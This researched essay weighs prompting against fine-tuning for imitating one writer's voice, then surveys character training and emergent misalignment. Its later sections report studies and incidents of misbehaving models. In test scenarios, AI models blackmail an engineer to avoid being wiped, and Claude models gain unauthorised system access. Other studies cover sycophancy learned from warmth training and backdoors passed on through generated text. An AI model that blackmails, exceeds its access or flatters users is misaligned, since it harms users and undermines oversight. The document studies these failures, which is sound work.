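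Baumler and colleagues suggest that people may have overlooked the model's habits, or that the embedding may count features people don't regard as part of their style. The measurement was also rough, because it relied on only two unaided texts per person, both written for different tasks from the edited ones. The researchers didn't ask other readers, who might have noticed what the writers missed. Writers can evidently be satisfied with their edits before they have restored their own voice, so Pellow's approval of a draft she has just spent an hour fixing isn't enough to show that it sounds like her.

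In *Fable is very good*, the novelist Sloan (2026) praises Anthropic's Claude Fable for fitting into his eccentric code but says it "can't match my writing style". He argues that a paragraph involves far more choices than a piece of code, and that matching his choices would mean simulating "a whole human mind and body" and their history. He had been using Fable mainly for programming and describes no writing test, so his view is weak evidence about what the model can do with a careful prompt and no evidence about fine-tuning.

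The reader study addresses part of Sloan's reasoning. A model evidently doesn't need an author's whole history to write 450 words that trained readers find closer to the author than a skilled human imitation. But the summary had already supplied the events, and the readers weren't the authors being imitated. Sloan could still be right about choosing what to write about, or about what only he would notice in his own prose.

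Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the study's expert judges after revealing which texts came from models. One was "pretty horrified" at having failed to recognise the machine's writing, and another worried about having rewarded readability over originality. These reactions make the blind judgments more believable, since the judges clearly had not set out to favour the models.

Lit Hub's *Vauhini Vara and Karan Mahajan*, which introduces a conversation between the two novelists, also overstates the result. It describes graduate students preferring imitations of writers such as Junot Díaz "to the writers themselves". The published studies always compared the model's imitation with one written by another person. Chakrabarty and Dhillon left out the original writers' passages because readers might recognise them or find them online.

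### When to prompt and when to train

Prompting is the better choice for someone with a few dozen sentences. Forty sentences of Pellow's usual length contain about 500 words, which fit easily into a prompt, and a model trained on so little text would probably memorise the sentences. The next step is to find whole passages, even old emails or letters.

Fine-tuning becomes worth trying when a writer has about two books' worth of finished prose of one kind, the low end of what the reader study used. Less may be enough, but the reader studies didn't test it. A weekly newsletter of 450 words is about 23,000 words a year, so Pellow would reach 100,000 words in a little over four years. Most of the training data would then come from her back issues. Her graded sentences would still be useful for preference pairs and for checking the filter.

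She can't simply repeat the study's method, because OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning service to new users. Her realistic choice is between a leading model with a good prompt and a smaller open model with an adapter, and cost hardly matters for one newsletter a week. The smaller model could sound more like her but still write worse newsletters, because it may not handle her notes as well.

She can decide with a blind comparison on the reserved newsletters that she hasn't used to choose the prompt. The trained model and the prompted model write from the same notes, and regular readers pick the draft closer in voice to a real passage from another issue. Ten readers and six newsletters give 60 choices. If 44 favour the trained model, readers probably prefer it between about 62% and 84% of the time, though the range should be somewhat wider because each reader votes several times. If only 33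 do, the result is consistent with no difference, and she should keep the prompt.

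## Can a written constitution give a model a character as well as a voice?

If readers do prefer the adapter, Pellow has a model that writes newsletters in her voice. She may also want it to behave like her when a reader asks about a damp wall, by admitting that it hasn't seen the wall and saying that the plaster will fail. Character training is fine-tuning meant to give an assistant lasting traits and values as well as a manner of speaking. It also starts from a written document, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which runs to about 20,000 words. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss that constitution's use in supervised training and in reinforcement learning, where a model's answers are scored and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

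A much shorter document can give a small model a manner that is hard to remove. It is harder to establish whether a document also changes what a model does, and most of the evidence comes from Anthropic.

### Ten statements in the first person

Maiya and colleagues published their full method for character training, along with the code, data and trained models. Each of their constitutions is a list of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". In this form, Pellow's rule about mishaps would read "I report a mishap as a plain fact and leave it there." The researchers revised their lists after testing early models, so a first draft may work less well than their results suggest.

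The researchers wrote lists for 11 personas. Eight are mostly about manner: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical and poetic. The other three are more about values. The "flourishing" persona tells hard truths and puts humanity's good first, the "loving" one is gentle and validates feelings, and the "misaligned" one hides harmful advice behind a helpful manner. They trained each persona into three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B).

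The first stage of training uses DPO. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, acts as the teacher: it receives the ten statements and answers questions in character, while the small model answers the same questions without the statements. The teacher's answer is the preferred text, and the small model's is the rejected one. Some of the questions came from a general dataset. For the rest, the researchers wrote several questions by hand to bring out each statement, and another model used them as examples to write many more. These targeted questions made the training much more efficient, presumably for the same reason that Pellow needs a few requests for each of her rules.

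The two answers in each pair differ much more than near misses would, because GLM wrote the preferred one and Llama wrote the rejected one. DPO therefore rewards everything GLM does differently from Llama, including habits that none of the ten statements mentions. This hardly matters for a sarcastic assistant, but someone using the recipe to reproduce one person's prose would also be teaching the model GLM's prose.

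In the second stage, the small model wrote its own training data. It responded 1,000 times to each of ten prompts for self-reflection, such as a request for a long Wikipedia-style biography. It also generated 2,000 ten-turn conversations in which it played both sides. In one, two sarcastic Llamas discussed watching paint dry in extreme detail. The researchers then ran SFT on all 12,000 texts. This stage is meant to let the model fill in details of the character that the original list left out. The nonchalant Llama, for instance, wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and that it had eight guiding principles. Maiya and colleagues found the conversations much more varied than the self-descriptions and reported that including them made the finished model write better.

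### Choosing between two traits

Asking a trained model to describe its own personality is a poor test, because earlier studies found that such descriptions only weakly match people's impressions of the model. Maiya and colleagues instead measured what they call revealed preferences. They gave the model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without saying which. The model then answered an ordinary user's question, and a judge model labeled the answer with the trait it showed.

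The traits came from a list of about 150. From 25,000 such answers, the researchers calculated an Elo score for each trait, as chess federations do for players. In the usual version of the formula, traits with scores $R_A$ and $R_B$ meet with this probability of the model choosing $A$:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A trait 200 points ahead of another would win about 76% of the time. Each trait appeared in roughly 330 comparisons, but any particular pair was compared only about twice, so the scores are a better guide to a trait's general standing than to the result of any one comparison.

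The results were mostly as hoped. The flourishing and loving constitutions both made arrogance less likely, even though they listed only what the assistant should be. The flourishing models moved further towards ethics and away from flattery, while the loving ones became more contemplative. Misaligned models became more argumentative and less remorseful.

Before training, the three models ranked the traits quite differently. Qwen was more methodical and formal, Llama preferred to be colloquial, and with one wording of the instruction Gemma's top trait was "anxious". The average correlation between their rankings was 0.44, where 1 would mean an identical order. After training on the loving constitution it was 0.87. To put that in terms of positions, the standard formula for rank correlation gives the average squared difference in a trait's place as

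$$\overline{d^2} = \frac{(1-\rho)(n^2-1)}{6}$$

In a ranking of 150 traits, a typical trait's position differed between two models by about 46 places before training and about 22 afterwards. That is a large change, but the models still disagreed more than "0.87" might suggest.

The constitution may have produced the agreement between the three models' rankings, but all three also learned from the same teacher's answers, and that teacher, GLM, was also the judge. Training three models on GLM's answers to the same questions without a constitution would probably bring their rankings somewhat closer too. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that judge models may introduce "bias and circularity", and they recommend using human raters and repeating the test with other judges.

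The test also mostly covers ways of interacting, and the model gives up nothing by choosing one over another. If a model picks "supportive" over "pedantic" in a chat about holiday plans, that shows which manner it favours, but not whether it would admit a mistake.

### Telling the model to drop the act

A persona that exists only in a prompt is easy to remove. Maiya and colleagues had their models answer 500 questions, then answer them again with an added instruction to break character. One of the eight versions of this instruction told the model to ignore any role-play and answer in a way that "feels true to your real identity". They then used a small classifier, trained on the ordinary answers, to predict the persona from each new answer.

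When the persona came from a system prompt, these instructions often brought back the generic helpful assistant. Activation steering, which adds a pattern to the model's internal activity to push it towards a trait, held up well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. The fully trained models did best on average.

In a second test, the trained model had to continue a conversation that had started out of character. The original, untrained model answered the first question, and the user then wrote "Tell me more". The scores are F1 scores, where 1 means the classifier always recognised the right persona.

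| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO from the teacher only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO, then SFT on the model's own texts | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The second stage helps here. Pellow would face the same situation if she pasted a chatbot's draft into the conversation and asked her model to continue. A model trained on preference pairs alone might go back to writing like the chatbot, and some training on longer exchanges could prevent that.

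Maiya and colleagues also compared how coherent the answers were, again using GLM as the judge. GLM chose the trained Llama over a prompted one 89% of the time, and the trained Qwen 93% of the time. It chose the trained Gemma 57% of the time, which is within the margin of error of an even split. GLM may have partly favored text that resembled its own.

These results support the claim that training changes a model's default manner, the one it returns to when someone tells it to be itself. Maiya and colleagues describe this as character learned at a greater "depth" than role-play. However, the second stage of training consists of thousands of texts in which the model describes who it really is. The test is therefore less adversarial than it looks, because an instruction to be true to its "real identity" is fairly close to the training data.

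These tests also did not ask a model to take on a different role. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, nostalgebraist describes giving Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, a system prompt that set the date as May 2028 and implied that the model was a misaligned superintelligence. The model played the part with complete commitment. nostalgebraist did this for fun, and playing a character well doesn't mean the model has become that character. More importantly, nostalgebraist argues that a developer wants the model to respond to its context and also to keep a fixed persona, and that there is no clear sign that it can have one without the other.

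Pellow would have to decide how persistent she wants the voice to be. If a reader writes that the kitchen smells of gas, the model should drop its dry tone and tell the reader to leave the house. The model should also follow at least some instructions to drop the voice.

### Manner is weak evidence of values

The classifier in these tests recognised the manner of an answer, so it would presumably apply the label "loving" to an answer full of concern for the reader's feelings, even if the advice were wrong.

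People make a similar mistake with prose. In *nielsrolf's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2023, the user nielsrolf describes reviewing more than 100 applications, nearly all polished with Claude, and coming to dislike Claude's writing. Claude called seemingly everything "genuinely interesting", which made it obvious that style and content are only loosely connected. When a person used the phrase, it used to be a small sign that something had interested them.

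Maiya and colleagues also ran tests that don't use a judge or depend on the model's manner. They evaluated models with the three value-related personas on five standard benchmarks, all scored as percentages. One was TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model favours true answers over common misconceptions.

| Persona | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.9 | 54.7 | 43.9 |
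| Flourishing | 42.9 | 47.9 | 44.5 |
| Loving | 45.4 | 47.4 | 46.6 |
| Misaligned | 34.1 | 35.6 | 35.8 |

The results for the misaligned constitution are the study's best evidence that a written constitution can change conduct. That constitution includes a statement about giving advice that seems plausible but may mislead, and the teacher gave such advice in its answers. The small models then got worse at telling true from false in a test format that has nothing to do with tone. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, also fell from 67.4 to 53.9.

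The flourishing persona, described as "a candid assistant who tells hard truths", made no model clearly more truthful on this test, and Qwen's score fell by about seven points. Maiya and colleagues say the only notable losses came from the misaligned persona, but Qwen's drop is hard to dismiss when each score has a standard error of 1.2 points. The drop may have a cause other than reduced truthfulness, such as a change in how the model handles short answers, since Qwen's score on a different benchmark rose by more than ten points. Still, training a model to sound candid evidently doesn't guarantee better answers.

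The researchers acknowledge other limits of the study. All three models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the benchmarks leave out programming, creative writing and tool use. Nobody knows exactly why the self-written texts help.

### Training on the reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested conduct more directly. Their scenarios give a model a goal, some tools and an unethical shortcut. In one, the model learns from company emails that a man named Kyle, who is about to wipe it, is having an affair, and it can blackmail him. Other scenarios let the model sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. All the scenarios are fictional. Most of the experiments used old models (Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or their base models).

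To fix this, the researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas, kept only the transcripts in which the model behaved well, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on those, but this barely worked. They then generated new answers with an extra instruction in the prompt telling the model to think carefully about its role, be transparent and keep to established rules. They removed the instruction before training, as Pellow does with her document. The new answers reached the same decisions but discussed the ethics more.

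In a third dataset, the *user* faced the dilemma. In one example, an engineer at a power grid asks whether to let automated defences act with less human approval. The reply gives no threshold, but explains why the approval rule exists and who should be involved in changing it.

| What Sonnet 4 trained on | Tokens | Average misbehaviour in the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
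| Similar dilemmas, model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, model also discusses the ethics | 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

The models in the last two rows look equally good in these scenarios but differ outside them. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate, broader automated audits, where the model trained on advice did best. Anthropic had also trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the similar dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it hides the symptom that would have alerted them to the problem.

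The improvement came largely from the quality of the replies, not from the subject of the advice. To make the dataset, Claude wrote a scenario based on part of the constitution, improved the scenario, drafted a reply, and then rewrote the reply with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without the final rewrite, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time, nearly as often as with no extra training. Without the improvement to the scenario, it misbehaved 2% of the time. These results are encouraging for anyone with a small dataset and time to revise it.

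Kutasov and colleagues conclude that demonstrations of good behaviour often aren't enough and that a model has to learn why the behaviour is good. Their closest test of this is the comparison between 15% and 3%, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons. The instruction used to produce the better answers asked for transparency and deference to humans as well as careful thought, so the answers may differ in more than their reasons. The conclusion is plausible, but most of the results would also fit the conclusion that the examples need to be much better.

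Another method teaches a model the constitution before training it on any conversations. The researchers had Claude write blog posts, podcast transcripts and other documents about the constitution, along with stories about AIs that behave well. Training a base model on these texts and then on ordinary chat data cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories didn't target blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. Documents taught the contents of the constitution better than the same material rewritten as questions and answers. In a test on small models, the benefits survived later reinforcement learning.

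Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) better isolate the role of the document. They first trained models on texts discussing a specification of how the model should behave, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on the same examples could end up with different values, depending on which specification the earlier texts discussed. A set of examples can fit several sets of values, much as one of Pellow's unexplained labels fitted several rules.

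### Why alignment training can also generalise poorly

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, the same company's interpretability team was more pessimistic. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey gives this as one reason to study models' internal workings. The team wants to know why Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

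These two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues report the methods that worked best after much searching, whereas Lindsey describes what often happens. Kutasov and colleagues also report an example of what Lindsey describes, in which training on tens of millions of tokens of dilemmas fixed the matching test but did not change the audit results. Both accounts are true if most attempts at character training resemble that one and a few resemble the advice dataset.

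The successes were also partial. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, which shows that it generalised from the documents, but 19% is still too high for the model to be trustworthy. After training, models also gave different answers when asked what *Claude* believes and what *they* believe, and this gap remained even in Opus 4.5. A model can apparently learn a good deal about a character without fully taking it on. Sonnet 4 also behaved worse in scenarios where the AI wasn't called Claude.

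Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes harder cases from later models. In three incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, and in a fourth, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The models were deliberately run without their usual cyber safeguards, and in the first three cases a configuration error had given them internet access. Anthropic blames its own operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic has used their methods in every production model since Opus 4.5, so the methods presumably didn't prevent this behaviour.

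Results are more optimistic for problems that researchers can already measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods against ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in audits lasting several turns, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But all ten faults had public benchmarks before the work began, and a character is supposed to cover situations that have none.

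### A document about prose alone

The reasons in Pellow's style constitution only cover how to write. The fact that her readers have all owned a boiler doesn't help a model advise a reader who is selling the house and asks whether to paint over a damp patch before the viewing. The model's answer will depend on whatever character its developer gave it, unless her training has altered that character. Training on style data can change a model's conduct in ways that nobody intended.

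She also can't expect teaching the model the voice to make it honest. If Li and colleagues are right about examples, a writer who checks everything could have written her good example sentences, but so could one who merely sounds sure.

The easiest way to improve the constitution is to add a short section on conduct that gives a reason for each rule. One rule might be "Say so when you haven't seen the wall, because a reader may spend two thousand pounds on your answer." That reason also applies to roofs, wiring and surveyors' reports, which a rule about walls alone wouldn't cover.

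If she trains a model, some of the training replies have to reflect the conduct section. She could write a few dozen requests in which the pleasing answer and the honest one differ, have the model draft replies, and then rewrite each one while consulting that section. In a reply to the man with the gypsum plaster, for example, she could replace "It will hold" with "But it's gypsum and the wall is damp, so it will probably be on the floor by March." This keeps the voice and adds the reason. She should also include some requests for advice about other people's dilemmas, such as the one about the damp patch, since that kind of data generalized best for Kutasov and colleagues.

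The main reason for doubt is the difference in scale. Anthropic used three million tokens, which is over two million words, or nearly a century of Pellow's newsletters, and it was training its own models with its own tools. A few dozen careful replies may only bring out habits the model already has. That would still be worth an afternoon of Pellow's time, provided she tests the result on questions unlike the ones she wrote.

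The finding about names suggests that "Draft this in Joan Pellow's voice" is a safer prompt than one that begins "You are Joan Pellow." The second wording tells the model to be someone other than the assistant its developer trained, and the model might lose some of the assistant's better habits as a result. The first requests only a change in the prose. Kutasov and colleagues tested AIs in stories about sabotage, which are very different from a newsletter about gutters, but the safer wording has no downside for her.

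## Can training on style alone change how a model behaves?

Training a model on Pellow's sentences could change more than its prose. The model could also become less accurate, more likely to agree with readers or less careful about safety. This seems to depend heavily on the style. In the experiment closest to her case, training on one tone made models less accurate, while training on the opposite tone mostly didn't.

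### Training a model to sound warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) started with 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations. They had GPT-4o rewrite each reply to sound like a close, caring friend, and told it to keep the facts and meaning. They then used SFT to train five models on the rewrites, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, and tested the trained models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

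The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the test. The warm models got more wrong on all four tests, and error rates also depended on what the user added to the question.

| What the user wrote | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 percentage points |
| The question, with admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question, with sadness | 11.9 |
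| The question, with a wrong answer the user believes | 11.0 |
| The question, with a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract reports a rise of 10 to 30 points, but the average rise for plain questions was 7.4. The larger figures probably come from particular models and the harder conditions. Even 7.4 points is a lot for a change of tone. Agreeing with a user's mistaken belief is a form of sycophancy, and Pellow should worry about this error most, because the man with the damp wall already hopes that his gypsum plaster will last.

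General damage from training doesn't explain the result well. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their answers were shorter, but the average rise was still 7.0 points after adjusting for length.

In the best control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten in the opposite tone, to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The error rates of these "cold" models ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 points below, depending on the model and the condition. So training on a style can leave accuracy unchanged and may even improve it.

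The cold models also help rule out a simpler explanation, that GPT-4o introduced factual mistakes while making the replies warmer. The researchers compared only 50 of the rewrites with the originals, so they could have missed some mistakes. But according to an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), GPT-4o produced the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. The cold models would therefore have learned most of the same mistakes.

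Warmth is less clearly a matter of style alone. GPT-4o's instructions included reassurance and "acknowledging and validating" the user's feelings, which affect what a reply does as well as how it sounds. The earlier version includes a warm Mistral model's answer to a question about who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in 2000. The answer begins by apologising for an earlier mix-up and telling the user "You're absolutely right", although the printed question contains no claim to agree with. The model seems to have learned to agree with users as part of the tone.

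Keeping the voice in a prompt doesn't fully avoid the problem. When the researchers gave three models without warmth training the warmth instructions as a system prompt, accuracy also fell, though usually by a smaller amount and less consistently.

Pellow's voice is closer to the cold style in its short, plain statements and closer to the warm one in its kindness to readers. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, training on examples of warm but honest disagreement. "That's a tidy job for a first wall. It will be on the floor by March" is an example of such disagreement.

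### Swearing and unpopular tastes

Other experiments looked for a more dramatic effect called emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model give harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers first saw it in models trained to write code with security holes. They usually test for it by asking a few dozen open-ended questions, such as what the model would wish for, and having another model score how well each answer fits human values.

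The cleanest test of style is *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*. Its author, who posts as megasilverfist, had Llama 3.1 8B write about topics from Wikipedia, then had another model add swearing without changing the facts. Two models removed rewrites that had become hostile or inaccurate, leaving about 2,000. The author trained one Llama on these rewrites and another on the originals as a control.

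The judge model gave many of the sweary model's answers very low scores, even after megasilverfist told it to ignore profanity. After reading the 75 worst-rated answers, megasilverfist judged 10 clearly malicious and two merely selfish. Most of the rest were rude or a bit incoherent, and all of them sounded like someone who swears a lot. The control model produced no malicious answers. So training on a style changed the model's behavior, but much less than the automatic scores suggested. One person did nearly all the grading, on one small model, so the result needs repeating.

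In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff trained GPT-4.1 on harmless answers that stated unpopular preferences in music, architecture and other matters of taste. Afterwards, 15.9% of the model's answers to the usual test questions were misaligned. Training on popular preferences, expressed in the same contexts and with the same force, had a notably smaller effect. Stating the unpopular preferences mildly, or explaining them at length, didn't remove the effect, which also appeared in a Qwen model.

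Woodruff chose preferences of a kind that models with emergent misalignment already tended to express. The result is therefore less alarming for people whose unusual taste wasn't selected that way, such as a newsletter writer who likes ugly bungalows.

The percentages also depend heavily on how researchers score the answers. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored identical answers with different judge models and cut-offs and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They found a rate of 5.9% when they repeated Woodruff's training on Llama 3.1 8B, and 4.5% after training on harmless answers with scatological themes, an idea from the blog post *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*. In *we need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, several benign datasets also seemed to misalign a small Qwen model under the usual scoring, but the researchers questioned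 the method after reading the answers.

For comparison, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 27% to 35% for models trained on the kinds of medical, financial and sports data that reliably cause emergent misalignment. Those models answered different questions, so the comparison is only rough.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) includes null results too. Researchers at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on bad advice in several subjects and saw broad misalignment, but matching sets of good advice didn't cause it. They also trained models on text written by people, which is the closest of these datasets to Pellow's back issues. Broad misalignment then appeared only if the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. When a model had become misaligned from training on insecure code, further training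 on 200 benign examples was enough to suppress the misalignment completely.

A model can also become less safe without becoming hostile. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) found that training on superficial style patterns made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. It proposes mixing some safety examples into the training data. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 213 versions of two models, fine-tuned on tasks that weren't necessarily harmful. On average, the models became riskier in many categories, but both became safer on copyright. Some drift therefore seems normal after any fine-tuning, whether or not the data concern style.

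### How far a narrow lesson spreads

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model on archaic bird names could make it answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. People who used those names had beliefs about politics and technology, though the names contain none. Pellow writes about old houses, so a model trained on her vocabulary might conceivably recommend old building methods more often, but nobody has tested this.

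Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how far such effects spread. They trained five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on answers that were either unsafe or sycophantic, all within one subject. They then counted how often the behaviour appeared in that subject and in others. The two rates were related by

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

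where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into the matching point on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose that $\alpha = -1$ and $\beta = 0.6$, which are made-up values. A model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would then give them to about 16% of questions about DIY. At 84% on medical questions, the figure for DIY would be about 34%.

Sycophancy spread almost completely from one subject to another, so a model that flattered users in 60% of its answers about law, for example, would do so in roughly 60% of its answers about sport.

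Changing the usual training settings didn't help much. A lower learning rate or a shorter run reduced the spread of the behaviour mostly because the model learned less of it. Training only the last three layers reduced the spread of unsafe answers, but not of sycophancy. The training data openly contained the bad behaviour, so these results don't show that a neutral style causes it. They do suggest that if Pellow's training replies flatter readers about their plastering, she should expect the model to flatter them about everything else.

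*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* found that a model can learn to misbehave only in the subject it was trained on, but that misbehaving across subjects is a more stable and more efficient solution. Experts surveyed beforehand failed to predict this broader effect, called emergent misalignment, so intuition is probably a poor guide to how training on a harmless-looking dataset will affect a model.

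### Traits hidden in generated text

Pellow can read her training set and remove anything flattering, but a model trained on another model's output can pick up traits that the text doesn't show. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. In their best-known experiment, they told a "teacher" model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and filtered out anything that referred to the trait. "Student" models trained on the numbers chose owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misaligned teachers passed on misalignment in the same way. The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student started as the same model.

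Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested something closer to machine-expanded sentences in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal and then to paraphrase 1,000 sentences about other things, such as how microscopes work. Another model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the paraphrases. For the control, they trained another copy on paraphrases from a model given no favourite animal.

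The preference for dolphins rose 19.1 percentage points more than in the control, and the preference for eagles rose 11.1 points more. The rises for elephants and wolves were under 3 points, and the result for owls could have been due to chance. Paraphrasing insults about dolphins raised the preference for them almost as much, by 18.1 points. The student evidently learned from the teacher's wording, regardless of what the sentences said.

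Pellow's pipeline has the same structure if a model trains on sentences it wrote with her document in its prompt. She wants the model to learn the voice this way, but it might also learn anything else in the prompt. If she writes "You can't stand builders" to get funnier drafts, the model may still learn that attitude even if she removes every sentence about builders from the training data.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how this can happen. A system prompt such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's internal activity by roughly the same amount in the same direction, whatever it is writing:

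$$v = \text{average}(h_{\text{with the trait prompt}}) - \text{average}(h_{\text{with a neutral prompt}})$$

Here $h$ is the model's internal activity, written as a list of numbers. The shift slightly changes which numbers or words the teacher outputs. The student can reproduce those outputs by learning a similar shift, which also affects its answers about cats. When Blank and colleagues removed the shift from the teacher, nearly all of the effect disappeared. The same process worked with shifts towards writing styles, including Shakespearean and concise ones.

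The explanation also accounts for many of the failures. If a prompt's effect isn't close to a single shift, the student doesn't pick up the trait. A document with a dozen rules might be harder to pass on this way than "You love cats", though that is a guess. Different models also represent the same trait differently, so a student from another model family learns little about the trait from the teacher's choices.

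The effect can also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) used the standard Qwen system prompt to train Qwen on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. With an adapter of rank 32, the student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers under that prompt, 19.9% under a ChatGPT prompt and 12.9% with no prompt. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%. The effect weakened if the rank was too low or too high, disappeared when they trained all the weights, and never appeared in Llama 3.1.

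Researchers disagree about whether the effect requires LoRA. *Subliminal Steering* (2026), which steers the teacher directly instead of prompting it, reports that LoRA isn't required. Gisler and colleagues got their result through OpenAI's training service, which Ibrahim and colleagues describe as training all the weights, but Nief and colleagues point out that OpenAI doesn't publish the details.

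Training can pass on more serious traits. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports transferring a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) and a tendency to hack in tasks where the model acts as an agent. Small changes to the set-up affected the result.

Reading the example sentences more carefully won't reveal whether training on them will change a model's behaviour. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) tried to predict such changes before training. Checks based on keywords and meaning predicted no risk from one dataset, but a Qwen model trained on it favoured pandas in 63.4% of its answers.

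Even so, the risk to Pellow is probably small. If the same model writes the sentences and trains on them, it already has its own ordinary traits, so it could mainly pick up whatever her prompt added. She can keep attitudes out of the prompt. She can also generate the sentences with a model from a different family, although Gisler and colleagues describe the evidence on transfer between models as mixed. A different model would also still pass on its visible habits.

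### Evidence about the speaker, or general damage?

Two explanations compete for most of these results. One is that style is evidence about who is speaking. Marks, Lindsey and Olah compared a base model to an author who can write many characters, and on this view fine-tuning makes some of the characters more likely than others. In terms of probability, a training text $x$ changes the odds between two kinds of speaker, $A$ and $B$, by how much more likely $A$ is to write it:

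$$\frac{P(A \mid x)}{P(B \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid A)}{P(x \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

Suppose a quarter of the speakers a model can imitate soften bad news, and they are three times as likely as the others to write a certain warm reply. Given that reply, the probability that the speaker softens bad news rises from 25% to 50%. "The boiler stopped on Tuesday" is about equally likely from either group, so it barely changes that probability. Training doesn't perform this calculation, but the example shows why some styles might be riskier than others.

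The other explanation is that training on unusual text may weaken what the model learned earlier, including its safety training, whatever the text suggests about the speaker. Gupta and colleagues argue that many studies haven't ruled this out. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, also warn that lost ability can look like misalignment on the usual tests. Across eight models and 13 datasets, they found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways.

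The warmth results favour the speaker explanation, since cold training on the same conversations did little harm and most general abilities survived. The profanity results fit both explanations, because the answers matched a recognisable character but the model also became less coherent. Woodruff's control with popular tastes also fits both, because popular tastes are less unusual as text and so would do less general damage too. OpenAI's results with human-written data lean towards the damage explanation, because misalignment came with incoherence or was partly there already.

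Neither explanation is complete, because the starting model evidently matters as well as the data. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code training to versions of a model saved at different points in its pre-training. Some became more misaligned and others slightly safer. Pellow therefore can't assume that a dataset that was harmless on one model will be harmless on the next.

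Persona vectors show more directly what training changes. Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the method. Researchers turn a description of a trait into two sets of prompts, one that brings the trait out and one that suppresses it. The vector is the difference between the model's average internal activity under the two sets, much like the shift in Blank and colleagues' formula. Adding the vector while the model runs strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

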